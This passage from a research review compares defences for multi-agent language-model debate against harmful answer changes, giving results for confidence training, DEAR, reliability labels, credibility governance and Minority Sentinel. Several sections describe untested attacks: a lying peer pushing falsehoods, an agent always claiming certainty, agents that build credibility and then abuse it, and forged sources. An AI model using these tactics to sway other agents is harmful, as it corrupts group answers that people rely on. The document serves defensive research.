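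Choi and colleagues derived a limit under which debate leaves an average agent's belief unchanged. In theory, good confidence scores remove that limit. Zhu and colleagues add each answer's confidence score to an agent's tally, instead of adding one per answer. Suppose an agent with a tally of 6 to 4 in favour of the right answer sees three right answers with confidence 0.8 and two wrong ones with 0.4. Its belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 8.4/13.2, or 64%. If the confidence scores are swapped, its belief falls to 7.2/12.8, or 56%.

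The table shows average accuracy over six tests, with five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse start, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat the independent vote by about two points, but the voters were untrained, and a vote among trained agents might have closed some of the gap. Confidence training did not appear to reduce helpful flips. When Qwen debates began from the same first answers, it led to more corrections and preserved more right answers. But all the agents were honest, and agents that have learned to trust confidence scores might be especially vulnerable to one that always claims certainty.

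### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Another approach is to control which peers each agent consults. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents DEAR, a system that measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small neural network then selects which peers' responses each agent reads, and a second sets how random the agent's next answer is. Both networks learn from whether the group's final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged. The networks receive no record of which agents have been right before.

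The researchers tested groups of three copies of Qwen3-8B with different personas. They measured how often a lone agent with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer, and how often a lone agent with the wrong answer switched to the majority's right one.

| Test | Harmful flips, ordinary debate | Harmful flips, DEAR | Helpful flips, ordinary debate | Helpful flips, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
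| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Both rates improved on every test, so DEAR protected right answers without making corrections less common. Some of the rates are probably based on very few cases, though. The groups answered about 94% of the 400 GSM8K questions correctly, so there were few questions where one right agent faced two wrong ones.

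On four mathematics tests, DEAR averaged 72.3%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for an independent vote. On four question-answering tests, it averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for debate and 68.2% for the vote. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate.

In one transcript that shows how DEAR can help, three agents had to infer the number of loops in a physics diagram from a formula containing 1/(4π)⁶. One correctly said three, and the other two said six. DEAR had the correct agent reconsider without reading its peers' answers, while the other two read everyone's. One of those two then worked out that each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the sixth power means three loops. The other agreed a round later.

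The network's measurements show which agent is in the minority, but not whether it is right. Isolating that agent would protect a lone persuader just as well as a lone agent with the right answer, but the researchers didn't test a lone persuader. The networks also seem to learn patterns specific to a subject. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, a version trained on arithmetic scored 76.0%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate and 83.5% for a version trained on science questions.

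### Weighting peers by past reliability

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, give agents a memory of earlier debates and their correct answers. Before an agent revises, the system finds similar past debates and scores each peer:

(total similarity to past answers that were right) / (total similarity to all retrieved past answers).

Suppose a peer's current answer has similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 to three of its past answers, and only the first past answer was right. The current answer's score is 0.8/2.0, or 0.40. The system marks answers that score below 0.45 as low confidence and those above 0.55 as high confidence.

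The agent also sees the past debates themselves. When the group mostly agrees, the system chooses a more varied set, which can include debates where a similar majority was wrong.

The next table covers questions that most agents in an ordinary debate first answered wrongly. It compares the full system with a version that has the memory but no reliability labels, using three copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

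| Test | Harmful flips, no labels | Harmful flips, labels | Helpful flips, no labels | Helpful flips, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 29.4% | 22.2% | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Economics | 14.8% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 17.2% |
| Engineering | 41.0% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 26.9% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

The labels reduced harmful flips on three tests and increased helpful ones on three, with losses of about one point on the others. The full system averaged 60.7% accuracy, modestly above the 59.3% for a vote over repeated answers from one agent and the 57.1% for ordinary debate. Because the agents were copies of one model, the scores may reflect which kinds of answer tend to be right more than which agent is reliable.

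### When a reliable source turns out wrong

Agents are more easily persuaded by a mistake when it comes from an agent with a good record. Jin and colleagues build the memory in advance and don't update it during testing, so an agent that starts to fail would keep its good label. They also warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

Updating the record would help only slowly if all past answers counted equally. An agent with 90 right answers out of 100 would have to give 64 wrong answers in a row before its score fell below 0.55. Giving recent answers more weight would speed this up, but an honest agent could then lose its good label after a short run of chance errors.

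*Credibility Governance* updates influence after every round. In this study, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of 100 language model agents that divided resources between two research topics. They designated one topic as true and started 70 agents on the false one. An agent's influence is

confidence × e^(2c),

where c is its credibility, which starts at 1. If its credibility rises to 1.5, its influence is about 2.7 times that of an equally confident agent still at 1. Credibility rises when the topic an agent backs gains support, especially if the agent backed it early. Support from agents with low credibility counts for less, and the system penalises sudden surges that lack credible backing.

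Over 30 rounds, the society moved from its false majority to strong support for the true topic. It also recovered from a burst of misinformation better than societies with equal or stake-weighted votes, and it tolerated more attackers than the stake-weighted system. With very noisy evidence, every system fell towards chance. The study tracks support for each topic, not individual flips, so it doesn't show how many good corrections the system suppressed.

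Agents earn credibility by backing a topic that gains support, whether or not the topic is true. The true topic has an advantage because it progresses faster and agents see noisy reports of each topic's progress. But credible agents' votes count for more when support is measured, so a trusted group that backs the same mistake could sustain its own influence for some time. The starting conditions also favoured the true topic, since the ten agents with the firmest convictions all believed in it. The researchers didn't test an agent that earns credibility honestly and later uses it to spread a falsehood, or a group that secretly coordinates its votes.

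### Letting a minority overturn the majority

The vote count is a group's last chance to resist a false claim. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions alone and then debate for two rounds. The final vote was 2 to 1 on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Siding with the minority in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

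The researchers trained a program to recognise debates in which the minority is right. It uses 22 measurements of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, whether each side introduced new arguments, and how many agents changed their answers. Eight of the measurements come from GPT-4o, which rates the reasoning without knowing the correct answer. A set of decision trees combines the measurements into a probability that the minority is right, and the program overturns the vote if that probability is high enough.

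When the program overturned a vote, it was right 81.2% of the time, whereas always siding with the minority would have been right 25.5% of the time. A language model that judged the debates overturned more votes in which the minority was right, but it lowered overall accuracy, so it must have been right in fewer than half of its reversals. Each wrong reversal cancels the gain from a right one, so a method that overturns few votes but is usually right can improve accuracy more than one that corrects more errors.

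The results may somewhat overstate how well the program works. The researchers chose the probability threshold separately for each test to maximize net gain on predictions for debates held out of training. A threshold so high that the program never acts has a net gain of zero, so this search was unlikely to produce a loss. The researchers credit the program's success to its not being a language model, which should keep it from sharing the agents' blind spots, but GPT-4o's ratings weaken that explanation.

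The rule doesn't change any agent's answer, so it doesn't prevent helpful flips. Its main weakness as a defence is that an agent instructed to push a falsehood also holds its position and keeps producing new arguments. The program might mistake that agent for a correct minority and reverse a decision in its favour. The rule also can't correct an error that all the agents share.

### Recording votes and checking answers before discussion

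Because debate can eliminate most disagreement in one round, the safest time to record votes is before agents see one another's answers. In most debates, agents already answer alone first, so this adds almost no work. A developer can compare the votes before and after debate and examine the questions on which the winning answer changed. An outside check can also help more before the debate, as it did in Shu's experiment with program judges.

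An early vote does not protect agents against a falsehood they have already read in a shared document. Countering it requires evidence from outside that document. Hu recommends introducing this evidence before agents revise their answers, for instance by having one of them solve the problem again from scratch, run a tool or consult a source. This gives the agents something to weigh besides their peers' opinions.

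Hu also tried having a model state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, 37% of 76 harmful changes did not meet the conditions the model had stated. The conditions made these changes detectable but did not prevent them. It is unclear whether helpful changes broke the conditions less often.

### Can a system undo only the harmful changes?

Hu pointed out that a filter can single out harmful changes of answer only with information about which first answers were right. This is an obstacle to letting agents debate freely and then undoing their mistakes, which would be a simpler defence.

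In Hu's tests, a filter based on the model's confidence blocked about 95% of harmful changes but also most of the helpful ones. If peers caused 100 harmful changes and 50 helpful ones, ignoring the peers would undo them all and gain 50 right answers. A filter that undid 95 of the harmful changes and 40 of the helpful ones would gain 55, only five more.

Hu also modelled what this means for a large group. Let p be the share of agents that start right, μ the share of wrong agents that agree on the most common wrong answer, and r the wrong agents' average confidence divided by the right agents'. The right answer wins if p is greater than μr(1 − p), or equivalently if

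p > μr / (1 + μr).

With the measured averages of 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for r, about 37% of the group's agents need to start with the right answer. A filter lowers this threshold, but perhaps not by enough. In the simulation's hardest questions, wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least four to one. Of these questions, 98% still ended in a confident wrong consensus with the weakest self-knowledge measured in real models, and 41% did with the strongest. Avoiding nearly all of these failures would take a signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones about 96% of the time, and the strongest signal measured in real models does so 89% of the time.

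Some of the defences above nevertheless reduced harmful flips and increased helpful ones. Persuasion-balanced training challenges Hu's argument most directly, because the trained agents had no outside evidence when they decided. But they compared how plausible they found the two answers, which is the kind of self-knowledge Hu has in mind. The training seems to have taught them to use knowledge they already had, though it didn't make that knowledge reliable, since the trained Llama 8B still got about 40% of the test conversations wrong.

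DEAR and the reliability labels fit Hu's argument more easily, because both learned from questions with known answers and both change what an agent reads before it revises. Minority Sentinel is harder to reconcile with that argument because it acts after the debate, when Hu expects filters to fail. It draws on information that no single agent has, including the behaviour of three different models and the outcomes of past debates. It also changes the vote only in the few cases where its signal is strongest, and a signal that is mediocre on average can still be accurate in those cases.

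The argument is therefore convincing against filters that rely on an agent's own doubts, but it goes too far if it means no check after a debate can work. In Hu's experiments, agents also saw only how many peers chose each answer, not their reasons. Reasons give an agent something to check, as in the physics debate, although in Hao's experiments they misled agents about as often as they helped.

The table lists these defences alongside the warning and claim gates from earlier sections. Several of the gaps are attacks that nobody has tested.

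| Defence | Cue it addresses | Evidence | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-balanced training | Persuasive framing, expressed confidence | Llama 70B adopted 22.7% of falsehoods, down from 60.8% | Falsehoods the model finds plausible |
| Diverse starting answers | Early agreement | A right answer was present at the start on about 90% of questions, up from 74–79% | Rare wrong answers also get a place |
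| Trained confidence | Expressed confidence | With diverse starts, about 2 points better than a vote | Untested against an agent that always claims certainty |
| Choosing peers (DEAR) | Majority pressure | Fewer harmful and more helpful flips on all four tests | May protect a lone persuader |
| Reliability labels | Majority pressure | Fewer harmful flips on three of four tests | A trusted agent that starts to fail keeps its label |
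| Credibility governance | Popularity, claimed consensus | A simulated society overcame a false majority | Very noisy evidence; agents that build up trust and then abuse it |
| Minority Sentinel | Majority pressure | 81.2% of reversals were right | Unanimous errors; may favour a stubborn persuader |
| Votes and checks before debate | All cues from peers | A test corrected two verdicts before debate and none after | Falsehoods that agents read before their first answer |
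| One-sentence warning | False retrieved text | Up to 18 points better under voting when all agents had read the text | Unreliable against a lying peer |
| Claim gate with provenance records | Repetition, hidden shared sources | None of 240 attacks changed the stored belief in one test | Forged sources; true claims without available evidence |
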